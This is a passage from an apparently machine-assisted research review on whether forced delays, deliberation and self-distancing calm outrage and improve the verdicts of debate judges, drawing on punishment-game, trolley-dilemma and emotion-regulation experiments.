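Experiments 3A and 3B compared different ways of spending the delay. People punished less after a delay if they did a distracting task, and more if they ruminated, dwelling on how they felt about what had happened. The delay did not change how much people punished if they reappraised the event, which means thinking about it in a way that changes its emotional meaning. For example, someone might consider that the other player had misunderstood the rules. After a delay, the ruminators punished more than either of the other groups.

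The result for reappraisal compares reappraisers who waited with reappraisers who didn't, so it doesn't show that reappraisal failed. It fits two explanations. Reappraisal may work within seconds, in which case those who decided immediately had already calmed down and the delay had little anger left to remove. Alternatively, thinking about the event at all may keep people somewhat angry, which cancels the benefit of waiting.

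Wang and colleagues' results may help explain why the earlier experiments differed. The students in Maastricht spent their ten minutes on a questionnaire, which would have distracted most of them. Oechssler and colleagues' responders had a day to themselves. Some may have forgotten the offer while others brooded over it, which would fit people changing their minds in both directions.

A debate judge could easily brood too if the speech that made her angry stays on her screen for ten minutes and she has nothing else to do.

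But people can punish less without judging better. In the ultimatum game, responders hardly ever reject a fair offer, so there are almost no mistaken punishments for a wait to prevent. In Oechssler and colleagues' lottery group, the rejection rate for 8:2 offers was initially 25 percentage points higher than for 5:5 offers, and 20 points higher after 24 hours. If an 8:2 offer deserves punishment, the wait made responders slightly less discerning.

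### Punishing the right people

A test of whether a pause improves judgment has to include innocent people whom participants might wrongly punish. Psychologists in Düsseldorf did this in three online experiments using a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gained 10 cents if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 20 cents and the other player lost 10.

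Each participant played 20 rounds, each with a different partner. After each round, she could pay a few cents to take ten times as much from that partner. The partners were computer programs, and half of them cooperated. Participants didn't know they were playing with programs.

The psychologists used a statistical model to separate punishment for defecting from a general tendency to punish. A participant who has cooperated has no particular reason to punish a partner who cooperated too. If she does so anyway, the model attributes it to a punishment bias, *b*, which applies to everyone. When her partner has defected, she may punish him for that, with probability *P*. If she doesn't, she may still punish him because of her general tendency. Her overall rate of punishing defectors is therefore

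*P* + (1 − *P*) × *b*.

The psychologists call *P* moral punishment. Suppose a participant who always cooperates punishes 20% of cooperators and 68% of defectors. Then *b* is 0.2 and *P* is 0.6, because 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she starts punishing everyone more often, *b* rises, but if she starts punishing only defectors more often, only *P* rises.

The gap between her two punishment rates is *P* × (1 − *b*), or 48 percentage points in this example. If defectors deserve punishment and cooperators do not, this gap corresponds to a judge's discernment. A pause improves discernment by raising *P* or lowering *b*.

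The model also includes participants who defected. The psychologists called it hypocritical punishment when these participants punished another defector, and antisocial punishment when they punished a cooperator. These are technical labels, and "moral" punishment may be partly revenge, since the participant had just lost money to the person she was punishing.

The first experiment gave half of its 206 participants only five seconds to decide. Time pressure made them less discerning. They were less likely to punish someone for defecting (moral punishment), and more likely to punish someone for cooperating (antisocial punishment) or to punish at random (general bias).

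In the second experiment, half of the 508 participants could punish immediately, while the others had to wait 30 seconds and were told to think carefully about what to do. Those who waited showed more moral punishment and more hypocritical punishment, with no change in the general bias. Participants who had cooperated became harsher on defectors but not on people who had done nothing wrong, so their discernment improved. If the experiment had measured only the severity of punishments, the pause would have seemed to backfire.

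The third experiment made all 527 participants wait 30 seconds but varied what they thought about. Some considered whether punishing would be profitable, while others considered how fair their partner's behaviour had been and whether he deserved punishment. Thinking about fairness led to more moral punishment and less antisocial punishment. The general bias was also lower, but only when the analysis included the first four rounds, which the psychologists had intended as practice.

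All these effects were small. The second experiment combined the wait with the instruction to deliberate, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The third had no group that decided immediately, so it didn't test whether thinking about fairness is better than not waiting at all. And because the psychologists didn't measure anger, we don't know whether the participants who waited were calmer, angrier or neither.

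Still, the second experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that people punish on impulse and relent when they think. Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about mild unfairness in *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate* (2014). They showed 204 students a series of ultimatum offers and made them wait between 1 and 15 seconds before answering, with the offer still on the screen. Students rejected a 60:40 split more often after longer waits, but tended to reject a 90:10 split however long they waited.

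The evidence that waiting affected some offers differently from others was weak (one-tailed p = 0.0285). But such a difference is plausible, since 15 seconds is too short for much anger to fade and long enough to notice that £4 is less than half of £10. Ferguson and colleagues also counted eight earlier studies of time constraints in the ultimatum game and called their results mixed. Some found that people accepted more offers after a longer delay, and others found no effect.

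### When punishment comes late

Kundro, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2023) report in *Time and Punishment* that third parties punish an offender more severely the longer he has gone unpunished. They analyzed two archives with 160,772 punishment decisions and ran six experiments with 6,029 adults.

The larger archive covers 150,392 people sentenced for felonies in Cook County, Illinois, and the smaller one covers 10,380 New York police officers whom a review board had found guilty of misconduct. In both, longer delays went with harsher penalties, even after the researchers accounted for the type of offence and the number of charges. Kundro and his co-authors write in Scientific American's *Why Delays in Delivering Justice Lead to Harsher Sentencing* that the Cook County pattern was the same whether they measured the delay from crime to arrest, from crime to sentence or from arrest to sentence.

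Archival data can mislead because slow cases differ from quick ones in ways the records may not capture. For instance, a defendant who pleads guilty early often gets a lighter sentence, and his case ends sooner. The experiments avoid this problem by assigning the delay at random.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Doing Time* describes one of them, in which 450 people read about Jamie, who had stolen electronics worth thousands of dollars. Participants who read that the police arrested Jamie within 24 hours recommended an average of 10 months in prison, while those who read that the arrest took 30 days recommended just over 12 months. Both groups were about equally outraged, but the second group considered the delay more unfair, and the more unfair participants thought it was, the longer the sentence they recommended. The effect persisted when a fault in the security cameras had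 caused the delay.

Later experiments asked participants to set an extra fine.

| | Average fine, little or no delay | Average fine, six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Jamie stole from a charity to pay for a car, and the court will seize the car | $3,150 | $4,910 |
| Jamie committed vandalism and will go to prison | $2,010 | $2,580 |
| The same, but the judge didn't know about the delay | $900 | $2,550 |
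| The same, but the judge had already allowed for the delay | $790 | $840 |

The last two rows come from a single experiment with 3,062 participants. Once people knew that a court judge had taken the delay into account, they saw almost no reason to add to the fine. This suggests that they were trying to correct an unfair advantage.

That may not be a mistake, since Jamie had the use of the car for six extra months and someone could reasonably think this deserves a larger fine. A camera failure is a weaker reason for a longer prison sentence. In either case, the extra severity doesn't seem to come from outrage, which was similar in both groups and didn't explain the difference.

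Wang and colleagues found that waiting generally reduced punishment by third parties, the position a debate judge is in. Kundro says that third parties tend to want harsher punishments as time passes, while victims want milder ones, which might suggest that a forced delay would make a judge harsher. The results probably conflict because the researchers studied different delays. Kundro and colleagues' participants read about a delay between the offence and the punishment, then answered without having to wait. Wang and colleagues made people wait between learning of an offence and deciding what to do about it.

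Suppose a clinic hid the risks of surgery from its kidney donors ten years ago. A judge reads a debate about the case on Monday and gives her verdict on Tuesday. The ten years are part of the case, and may make her harsher because the clinic has escaped punishment all that time. The night between Monday and Tuesday is a forced delay, which gives her anger time to fade. A debater could exploit the ten-year delay by stressing that the clinic was never punished, much as news of an unpunished attacker affected the students in Goldberg and colleagues' film experiment.

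A judge might conceivably see the forced delay itself as an unfair advantage, for example if she thinks the clinic profits from every day without a ruling. The final experiment with Jamie suggests addressing this by telling her that the timetable already allows for the pause and that the pause favours neither side.

### What a judge should do while she waits

A pause is most likely to calm a debate judge if it comes after the last speech and before she commits to a verdict. Ten minutes is reasonable to try first, since the largest effects came from a delay of about that length and a full day had no clear advantage. She should spend the time on something unrelated, with the speeches off the screen.

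Distraction only deals with her anger. The Düsseldorf experiments suggest that she might also judge better if she then thought about what each side had actually done. In the kidney debate, she could do a puzzle for ten minutes and then answer a question such as "Did the donors know the risks when they agreed?" before giving her verdict. Doing the puzzle first should make the question less likely to set her brooding. None of these experiments tried the combination. One risk is that after ten minutes of puzzles, she may remember the word "monstrous" better than the argument about donor numbers. She would then need to see the arguments again before deciding, and the inflammatory passage might make her angry again.

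## Does longer thought change moral verdicts?

A pause also gives the judge time to think, which could change her verdict whether or not she calms down. Psychologists have studied this mostly with dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. An influential theory predicts that people who think longer become more willing to make the sacrifice. If the same held for debates, a forced delay in the kidney debate would help the side that counts the patients saved and hurt the side that says selling organs is wrong in itself. Large experiments have mostly failed to find that longer thought has this effect, although some evidence suggests that what people think about matters.

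### Greene's dual-process model

In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen, and the only way to save them is to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Both actions kill one person to save five, yet most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

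Joshua Greene explains this with a dual-process model, in which people have a fast, automatic response against doing the harm and use slower, more effortful reasoning to count the lives. As Patil and colleagues (2021) describe the model, the two processes operate independently and conflict in a dilemma. Few people override the strong automatic response to pushing the stranger, but the response to diverting the trolley is weak, so people usually choose to save more lives. Psychologists call the answer with the best consequences utilitarian, and the answer that obeys a moral norm, such as the norm against killing, deontological.

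The model implies that people should give fewer utilitarian answers when hurried and more when they have had time to deliberate. In *Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, Gawronski, Ng and Dale review the moral conclusions that some people have drawn from the model. If utilitarian answers came from more careful thought, that might seem a reason to trust them more.

### Hurried and delayed answers

Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, found early support for the model. In one experiment they gave 67 people either a short or long time to answer, and in another they told 80 people either to answer quickly or to deliberate thoroughly. People who answered faster gave more deontological answers, but only in dilemmas like the footbridge, where someone has to manhandle an innocent person and use him as a means of saving the others.

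In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues tested the prediction on far more people. In their main experiment, 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States answered four dilemmas. About half had to answer each one within 35 seconds, and the others had to wait 35 seconds before answering. Two of the dilemmas were the trolley cases. The other two asked whether to divert deadly fumes from a hospital room with three patients into a room with one, and whether to throw a dying passenger out of an overloaded lifeboat. The table shows how many people approved of the sacrifice.

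| | Under 35 seconds | After 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% |
| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| Average of all four | 48.6% | 45.3% |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.103). The footbridge result was clearly significant, but it goes against Greene, who expects the footbridge to show the strongest effect in the other direction. Some hurried participants might not have taken in the text and answered at random, which could explain the footbridge result by pulling a low figure like 15% towards 50%, but can't explain the switch dilemma, where hurried answers were further from 50%.

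In a second experiment, with 311 people in Sweden, researchers tired participants' minds or kept them occupied, for example by having them remember a seven-digit number while they answered. This also made no clear difference overall.

A pooled analysis of 68 studies of this kind, from 44 articles and with 14,003 participants, gives a similar result. The studies encouraged or hindered deliberation by restricting time, giving instructions, tiring people out or making them do a second task. On average, more deliberation went with slightly more utilitarian answers, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12, p = 0.057). If half of all people would accept a sacrifice anyway, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 52%.

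Even this small average may be too high. Few small studies with results against Greene's model seem to have been published, and a standard correction for the missing ones lowers the estimate to −0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.05. An analysis restricted to dilemmas like the footbridge doesn't support the prediction either.

The studies most relevant to a forced delay are those that only restricted people's time. They supplied 33 of the 109 effects in the pool, and their average was not distinguishable from zero. Another 16 effects came from studies that combined methods, often by telling people to think carefully and making them wait. These averaged −0.09 (−0.18 to 0.00), so participants who deliberated more gave slightly fewer utilitarian answers.

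These averages may hide real effects that run in opposite directions in different settings, because results varied much more between studies than chance would produce. Many of the experiments also compared a deadline with a delay and had no group that answered at its own pace. A debate judge doesn't start with a 35-second deadline, so even a reliable difference between hurried and delayed answers wouldn't show that an extra wait changes her decision.

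The results may be weak because people notice both sides of a dilemma almost immediately. Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, compared ordinary dilemmas with reversed ones, in which the action would kill five people to save one. In the reversed version, both a rule against killing and a count of lives favor refusing. If people who refuse a sacrifice never consider the number of lives, they should be equally sure of their refusal in both versions. But they were less confident in the ordinary version, even when they had to remember a complicated pattern of dots while answering. They seem to have recognized, without much deliberation, that the sacrifice would save more lives, and refused anyway. If so, they wouldn't discover a new consideration by taking longer.

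### Separating norms, consequences and reluctance to act

Trolley dilemmas are also an imprecise measure of what people care about. Someone who refuses to push the stranger may be following the norm against killing, but he may also care little about the five workmen or dislike intervening in anything. Gawronski and Ng's *Beyond Trolleyology* describes the CNI model, which is designed to separate these influences by estimating a person's sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and general preference for inaction over action (I).

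This requires four versions of a dilemma. Suppose a surgeon could get a hesitant kidney donor to agree by hiding a small risk. In one version the lie would save the recipient's life, and in another it would only shorten the recipient's wait by a few weeks. A norm against deceiving patients forbids both lies. In the other two versions, a colleague is about to tell the lie, and the surgeon can stop him by telling the donor the truth. The norm now requires the surgeon to act, but the benefits of acting exceed the costs only in the version where the lie would shorten the wait.

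The model treats every answer as the end of a path through a tree:

```
Follows the consequences (C)
    -> acts if benefits exceed costs, otherwise does nothing
Doesn't follow the consequences (1 - C)
    |-- Follows the norm (N)
    |       -> acts if the norm requires it, does nothing if it forbids it
    |-- Doesn't follow the norm (1 - N)
            |-- Prefers inaction (I)        -> does nothing
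            |-- Prefers action (1 - I)      -> acts
```

C, N and I are probabilities, which researchers estimate from a person's or a group's answers to many dilemmas. When the lie would save a life, two of the paths lead to telling it, so the chance of approval is

C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

If C is 0.2 and both N and I are 0.5, this comes to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 40%. The table gives the same person's answers to all four versions, then shows how they change if one of the three quantities is different.

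| | Lie to save a life | Lie to save weeks | Stop a lie that would save weeks | Stop a lie that would save a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0.2, N = 0.5, I = 0.5 | 40% | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| More sensitive to norms (N = 0.75) | 30% | 10% | 90% | 70% |
| More reluctant to act (I = 0.75) | 30% | 10% | 70% | 50% |
| Less sensitive to consequences (C = 0.07) | 30% | 23% | 77% | 70% |

Each of the three changes lowers approval in the first column from 40% to 30%. The version in that column has the same structure as a trolley dilemma, so a researcher who used only that version could not tell which change had occurred.

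In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) used the model to study reflection by telling some participants to think about the reasons for their answers and others to rely on their intuitions. The three experiments had 165, 249 and 503 participants, each of whom judged 48 dilemmas (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*).

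In all three experiments, people who thought about reasons were more sensitive to norms, nearly the opposite of what one would expect from Greene's model. Sensitivity to consequences rose only in the second experiment. Thinking about reasons lowered the general preference for inaction in the first experiment, raised it in the second and left it unchanged in the third.

In the third experiment, Ng and colleagues also told some participants to think about their intuitions before answering, and these participants did not become more sensitive to norms. Differences in response time did not consistently explain the results. It seems to have mattered that people looked for reasons, not just that they took longer. The researchers did not control which reasons people thought of, so we don't know whether participants mostly came up with norms or also considered consequences and set them aside.

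*Consequences, norms, and inaction*, a response to Gawronski and colleagues, criticizes the CNI model on the grounds that participants may interpret ambiguous dilemmas differently from the researchers. In the surgeon's case, a participant might expect the lie to come out and frighten away future donors, leading to more deaths than it prevented. She would reject the lie because of its consequences, but the model would tend to classify her answer as following a norm. If thinking about reasons makes people notice more such side effects, it could raise their measured sensitivity to norms without making them care more about norms.

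The inaction measure, I, is also hard to interpret. In a discussion of the model at Minds Online, a commenter asked whether it might capture everything left over after consequences (C) and norms (N). For instance, someone who answered at random would get C = 0, N = 0 and I = 0.5, the same I as a person with no preference between acting and not acting.

Still, the result is some reason for a designer of judging rules to doubt that reflection pushes people toward one kind of moral theory. After thinking about her reasons for ten minutes, a judge in the kidney debate might become more opposed to selling organs.

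### Time to consider an argument

A debate judge has just read several arguments, unlike a person thinking about a trolley problem, who has to supply her own. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, tested a situation closer to the judge's. Participants read about an adult brother and sister who choose to have sex, which most people condemn on emotional grounds. They then read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. Some had to judge the siblings immediately, and others had two minutes to think first. The argument's strength made more difference to participants who had time to think, and those in this group who read the strong argument became more accepting.

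A delay that makes a judge respond to good arguments and resist bad ones would improve her discernment, even on a question with no agreed answer.

The result has not held up. The original study had only 142 participants, according to Sykora and colleagues in *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two larger, preregistered replications with Czech students. In the first, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to reflect made a difference. In the second, with 717, the strong argument was slightly more persuasive, but two minutes of reflection didn't increase its advantage.

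The replications do not show whether the original effect was a fluke or depends on the people and setting. An argument that Harvard's participants found strong may not have seemed strong to Czech students, as was apparently the case in the first replication. That explanation fits the second replication less well, because students did respond to the better argument, but having two minutes to think did not strengthen their response.

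Paxton and colleagues also reported that people gave more utilitarian answers to dilemmas after doing the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions whose obvious answers are wrong. They reasoned that catching oneself in a mistake would encourage more careful thought. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the result, both of which failed.

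Some of the newer evidence is positive. A series of five studies extended Greene's model to other moral disputes, including whether an act can be wrong if it harms nobody. The researchers hindered deliberation with a second task or a deadline and encouraged it with puzzles or instructions. They concluded that the results strongly supported the model for harmless violations, which include the sibling case. This is hard to reconcile with the Czech results, though the five studies didn't test whether time helps people tell a strong argument from a weak one.

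### Waiting compared with other ways to encourage reflection

Another possible explanation for many of these null results is that people who have to wait don't think any harder. Researchers often check that a delay worked by confirming that participants took longer to answer, but the screen wouldn't let them answer sooner, so their longer response times don't show that they thought more.

Isler and colleagues (2020), in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, checked performance instead by giving 1,748 people a newer set of trick questions. One question was what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place. The correct answer is second, but the tempting one is first.

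Some participants had to wait 20 seconds before answering each question and saw an on-screen instruction to consider their answer carefully. Others wrote about a time when careful reasoning had served them well. Neither method clearly improved their scores. Participants did better when they had to explain each answer in at least a sentence, and also after a short "debiasing training". In the training, they answered three questions that illustrate common errors, such as ignoring how common something is, then saw the correct answers with explanations and wrote down what they had learned.

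A larger online experiment, with 3,667 people and 18 conditions, had similar results. Delays of 10 and 20 seconds again did not raise scores, nor did telling people to rely on reason. The full version of the debiasing training worked best. The researchers also recommend written justification and paying people for correct answers.

In the same experiment, the most effective way to lower reflection was to tell people that emotion leads to good decisions and that they should rely on it. This didn't make anyone angry, so it isn't evidence about outrage, but it does suggest that a debater might weaken the judge's reflection simply by telling her to trust her feelings.

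It makes sense that short delays fail to help with trick questions. Someone who is sure that overtaking the second runner puts her in first place has no reason to spend the 20 seconds rethinking her answer. A written explanation may make her notice the mistake, because she has to say who is still in front of her. A judge could similarly sit through a forced delay without reconsidering.

It is uncertain how far this applies to debates. The delays were much shorter than ten minutes, the questions mostly reward careful reading and have one correct answer, and none of the conditions involved a moral dispute. Training a judge to catch her own arithmetic or reading errors may not improve her judgment of organ sales. Earlier studies of written justification had mixed results, and some found that it can harm decisions when people already want a particular answer, as an angry judge might.

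A defender of Greene could reasonably argue that if short delays don't make people reflect, the failure of a delay to change moral answers in the trolley studies is weak evidence about reflection. In the pooled data, studies whose method passed a check did find a small effect in the direction he predicts, of 0.11 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.21), but the most common check only compared response times. Even if the defender is right, a forced delay would still be a poor way to make a judge think.

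### Thinking as a defence of the first reaction

Some psychologists doubt that thinking longer would improve moral judgment. Stanley and colleagues (2019) quote Jonathan Haidt's claim that moral reasoning is usually "a post hoc construction, generated after a judgment has been reached". He compares it to the work of a lawyer looking for evidence to support a conclusion, rather than that of a judge looking for the truth. On this view, an angry person given ten more minutes will spend them finding better reasons for the verdict she reached in anger.

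Some evidence suggests that people's stated reasons often aren't what produced their judgments. *Reasons or Rationalisations* reports experiments in which people judged taboo acts that harm nobody, such as an affair between siblings. Few of those who cited harm as their reason stated and endorsed the principle behind it and also applied it consistently. Some kept condemning the act when they couldn't give any reason, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. In a separate experiment on recognising bad arguments, people told to think analytically took longer than people told to go with their first impressions, but didn't change their minds more often.

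Haidt's view would also explain why extra time has so little effect on answers to trolley dilemmas. But Białek and De Neys's findings suggest another explanation, that people weigh both sides from the start and the balance doesn't change. The trolley studies can't distinguish between these explanations because they mostly record what people decide, not how they use the extra time.

The simplest version of the objection is that people look for reasons only to defend an answer they have already settled on. Participants' answers changed in Ng and colleagues' experiments, which counts against this version. Many participants may still have felt torn, leaned slightly towards the norm and then talked themselves into it. An experimenter could test this by asking people for their first inclination before they start thinking, though stating it might make them want to defend it.

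Haidt's claim is also strongest for judgments people make in private. He allows that a person can sometimes reason her way out of a weak intuition, but he thinks other people play a larger role in changing her mind. In a debate, the judge doesn't have to think of the opposing reasons herself, because one side has a strong incentive to supply them. Anger could cancel this advantage if she reads that side's speeches only to find fault with them.

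To test whether people use time for reflection to defend their first verdict, an experimenter could ask how confident they are before and after reflecting. If they become more confident but no better at telling strong arguments from weak ones, they probably spent the time defending that verdict. This would be worse than a delay with no effect, because more confident people may be harder to correct later.

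### Why a trolley dilemma is not an outrage case

Outrage requires someone to blame, but in most trolley dilemmas, including the footbridge case, nobody has done anything wrong. The participant is considering an action that hasn't happened yet, and she hesitates because she doesn't want to hurt anyone. There is also no advocate choosing words to make her angry.

Deliberation could shift outraged judgments in the opposite direction from judgments about the footbridge dilemma. In that dilemma, Greene expects deliberation to override a feeling that forbids harming someone. An outraged judge feels an urge to punish, so overriding it would make her more lenient. But in the Düsseldorf experiments, people who had to wait and think punished defectors more.

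Studies that change people's mood before a trolley dilemma come slightly closer to testing an angry judge, but they are rare and hard to interpret. In one, a good mood made people more willing to push the stranger. The siblings scenario is the closest of these cases to outrage, because it provokes strong condemnation of people who have already acted. But the feeling is mostly disgust, and the scenario has no victim whose treatment could make anyone angry.

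Paxton and colleagues' design would suit an outrage case with a different scenario. Participants could read a speech accusing a clinic of cheating poor donors, then either a strong or a weak defence of the clinic. Some would give a verdict at once and others would wait. The wait would have improved their judgment if it made them more responsive to the strong defence than to the weak one, but would only have calmed them if it made them kinder to the clinic whichever defence they read.

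## Does taking an outsider's view calm a judge?

Extra time does little good if the judge spends it defending her first reaction. In self-distancing, she examines that reaction as an onlooker would. This seems to calm people who are upset about something that happened to them. But a debate judge mostly gets angry about what happens to other people, such as poor kidney donors, and few experiments have tested whether self-distancing calms that kind of anger. The evidence also conflicts on whether it makes moral verdicts milder or harsher.

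### How people take distance

The simplest method is to talk silently to oneself using one's own name. Michigan State University's *Talking to yourself in the third person* (2017) gives the example of John, who asks himself "Why is John upset?" instead of "Why am I upset?" after his partner leaves him.

People can also replay the scene in their minds while watching themselves from a distance, like a fly on the wall. *Adaptive Reflection on Negative Emotional Experiences*, a review of this research, adds that people can distance themselves in time by looking at an event from an imagined future.

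Self-distancing takes longer in writing. In *Training for Wisdom*, Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021) asked people to write about an event from their day and their thoughts about it, using their own name as much as possible. Someone called Chris would write "Chris thinks" and "Chris feels" instead of "I think" and "I feel".

A debate judge named Maria could ask herself why Maria is angry at the side defending payment to kidney donors, picture herself reading the speeches at her desk, or write a paragraph about Maria's reaction. Most of the instructions in these experiments direct people's attention to their feelings rather than to the dispute that caused them. Maria could follow them without ever thinking about the donors, so a prompt for judges would also have to mention the arguments. A language-model judge could receive the same prompt, but findings about people are weak evidence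 of how it would affect a model.

### Calmer after an insult

In *Flies on the wall are less aggressive*, Mischkowski, Kross and Bushman (2012) tested whether distancing works on people who are still angry. To make the 94 students in the first experiment angry, they gave them seven seconds to solve each of 14 difficult anagrams while intense classical music played. The students had to answer over an intercom, and the experimenter kept interrupting to tell them to speak louder. The third time, he asked whether they could follow directions (Ohio State University, *"Self-Distancing" Can Help People Calm Aggressive Reactions, Study Finds*, 2012).

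The students then replayed the scene in their minds for 45 seconds. One group saw it through their own eyes and analysed their feelings. A second group also analysed their feelings, but watched the scene from a distance, as if it were happening to a faraway version of themselves. A control group got no instructions about viewpoint or feelings. The students who watched from a distance felt less angry and had fewer aggressive thoughts than those in either of the other groups.

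In the second experiment, 95 students believed that the rude remarks came from another student. They later competed against that person in a reaction-time game in which the winner could blast the loser with noise through headphones. Students who had taken an outsider's view tended to choose shorter and quieter blasts.

This experiment is good evidence that distancing can work within a minute of a provocation, though each group had only about 30 students. It doesn't show that distancing improves judgment, because the only person the students could punish was the one who had insulted them.

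Mischkowski says that distraction calms angry people only while it lasts. If so, distancing could help a judge who rereads the debate after a break, because she can distance herself while reading the offending speech.

In *Does Distanced Self-Talk Facilitate Emotion Regulation*, Orvell and colleagues report two large experiments on self-talk. People thought about bad experiences from their past or ones they expected in the future. Those who used their own name and other words in place of "I" reacted less emotionally than those who used "I". This held for mild and intense experiences, and for people who scored high on measures of emotional vulnerability.

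However, comparing self-distancing with a first-person perspective may overstate its benefit, because telling people to immerse themselves in an upsetting event may make them feel worse than they would with no instructions. A designer of judging rules wants to know how distancing compares with leaving the judge alone. Mischkowski and colleagues' control group allows that comparison for people who have just been insulted, but many experiments on distancing have no such group.

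It's also unclear why distancing works. Bremner (2013), in *Self-Distancing and Human Reflection*, gives the usual explanation, that people dwell less on the upsetting details and try harder to find a new way to understand the event. *Effects of positive reappraisal and self-distancing* tested this on about 380 people who thought about negative events from everyday life. Those who took distance felt half a standard deviation further from the event than the immersed group, but they reported going over what had happened slightly more and were no more likely to find a new way to understand it. A judge who refers to herself by name might therefore still brood over the offending speech.

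### Solomon's paradox

King Solomon was famous for judging other people's disputes wisely, but he managed his own life badly. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) asked whether most people are like this, and whether self-distancing would help them think about their own problems as wisely as they do about other people's.

They measured what they call wise reasoning, which has four parts: recognising the limits of one's knowledge, looking for a compromise, considering other people's perspectives, and seeing that events could unfold in several ways. In their first experiment, 104 students in romantic relationships imagined that either their own partner or their best friend's partner had been unfaithful. Students who thought about the friend scored about one standard deviation higher on wise reasoning than those who thought about themselves.

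In the second experiment, 120 students thought about either their own problem or a friend's, using either "I" or the name of the person with the problem. Those who used "I" for the friend's problem imagined being the friend. Students who used their own name for their own problem reasoned more wisely than those who used "I", and about as wisely as students who thought about the friend. A third experiment, with 469 adults recruited online, gave similar results for a betrayal by a friend or relative, though the benefit of distance was small. People aged 60 to 80 were no wiser about their own problems than people aged 20 to 40.

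Grossmann and colleagues later tested whether practice could make self-distancing a habit. In the first of two experiments, 149 people in Canada kept a diary for four weeks, in either the third person or the first. Before and after the four weeks, they wrote in a laboratory about a recent conflict of their own. Two raters who didn't know which kind of diary each person had kept scored these texts for wise reasoning from 1 to 5. The third-person group improved by 0.13 points and the first-person group by 0.02.

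The difference in improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the two groups' scores after the diary were not clearly different (p = 0.32). The third-person group seems to have started slightly lower, so part of its gain may be a return to the average. The second experiment is more convincing. It had 406 participants, lasted a week and added a group who kept a diary without instructions about pronouns. Scores rose by 0.31 points with third-person diaries, 0.16 with first-person diaries and 0.13 without instructions. The third-person group also scored higher than both other groups at the end.

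These effects are small. The final difference between third-person and first-person diaries corresponds to a correlation of 0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in scores. Xu, Zhang and Wang, who studied Solomon's paradox more recently, also mention small effects as a limitation, according to PsyPost's *New study examines the psychological mechanisms underlying Solomon's paradox*.

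Wise reasoning also differs from discernment because it includes looking for a compromise. That is sensible when a friendship is at risk, but a debate judge has to pick a winner. If one side has made up its evidence about donors, a judge who looks for a middle position rewards that side for doing so. Humility and attention to both perspectives seem more useful to the judge, and those were among the parts of wise reasoning that improved most in the diary experiments. But the raters scored how people wrote about their conflicts, not whether their conclusions were correct.

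### A judge who is already an outsider

Jason Moser, who led the research that Michigan State University describes, thinks third-person self-talk works because it makes people think about themselves more as they think about others. If distance works by turning an insider into an outsider, it may not help in debates where the judge is already an outsider. Maria, for example, has never met the kidney donors in the dispute she is judging.

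Grossmann and Kross's results on the friend's problem are mixed. In their second experiment, students who used the friend's name reasoned no more wisely than those who put themselves in the friend's shoes. In the third, using the name did help (p = 0.004), but only among the younger adults. Grossmann and Kross suggest that younger people have looser friendships, which added to the distance. That explanation came after the fact, and it seems to predict a benefit for a judge who doesn't know the donors at all.

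The comparison also suggests how an outsider might lose her distance. A judge who reads that clinics cheated poor donors may imagine being one of those donors, lying in a hospital bed with a complication nobody mentioned. She is then much like the students who imagined themselves in the friend's place. A skilled debater would encourage this ("Imagine that it was your kidney"), and a distancing prompt might undo it.

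A debater can also make the judge a target. If he claims that only someone with contempt for the poor could defend payment, and Maria was leaning toward payment, he has accused her too. That resembles the insult over the intercom, so the evidence on personal provocation becomes more relevant. But she might then be angry at the debater and rule against him.

Some experiments have tested distance on scenes that didn't involve the participants. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* describes two. In one, people felt less bad about unpleasant pictures when they imagined the pictures moving further away. In the other, they felt less bad after writing about such pictures in distant language. The paper also reports that distance appears to work particularly well on fear and anger.

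A newer experiment gives some reason to doubt that taking an outsider's view calms anger. Lim, Savage and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of emotion regulation strategies on experiential and physiological responses*, showed 45 people short videos, some neutral and others containing animal attacks or violence between people. For some videos, participants just watched. For others, they either took a mental step back, for instance by imagining someone observing them as they watched, or immersed themselves by imagining that they or someone they loved was in the scene. After each block of videos, they rated their emotions and typed up to five words describing what they felt.

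Compared with simply watching, taking distance made the emotions less intense by 0.29 standard deviations, and immersion made them more intense by 0.27. An experiment that compared distance only with immersion, without a neutral group, would therefore have made the effect of distance look nearly twice as large. Distance also reduced the number of words for fear but had no significant effect on words for anger, disgust or sadness.

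This experiment is the closest of these to Maria's position, since the participants stepped back from their own reactions to other people's suffering. But it was a weak test of anger, because each person saw only two blocks of unpleasant videos under each instruction, and an animal attack is more likely to cause fear than outrage. The experiment found no clear sign that distance reduces an onlooker's anger, but this doesn't show that distance has no effect.

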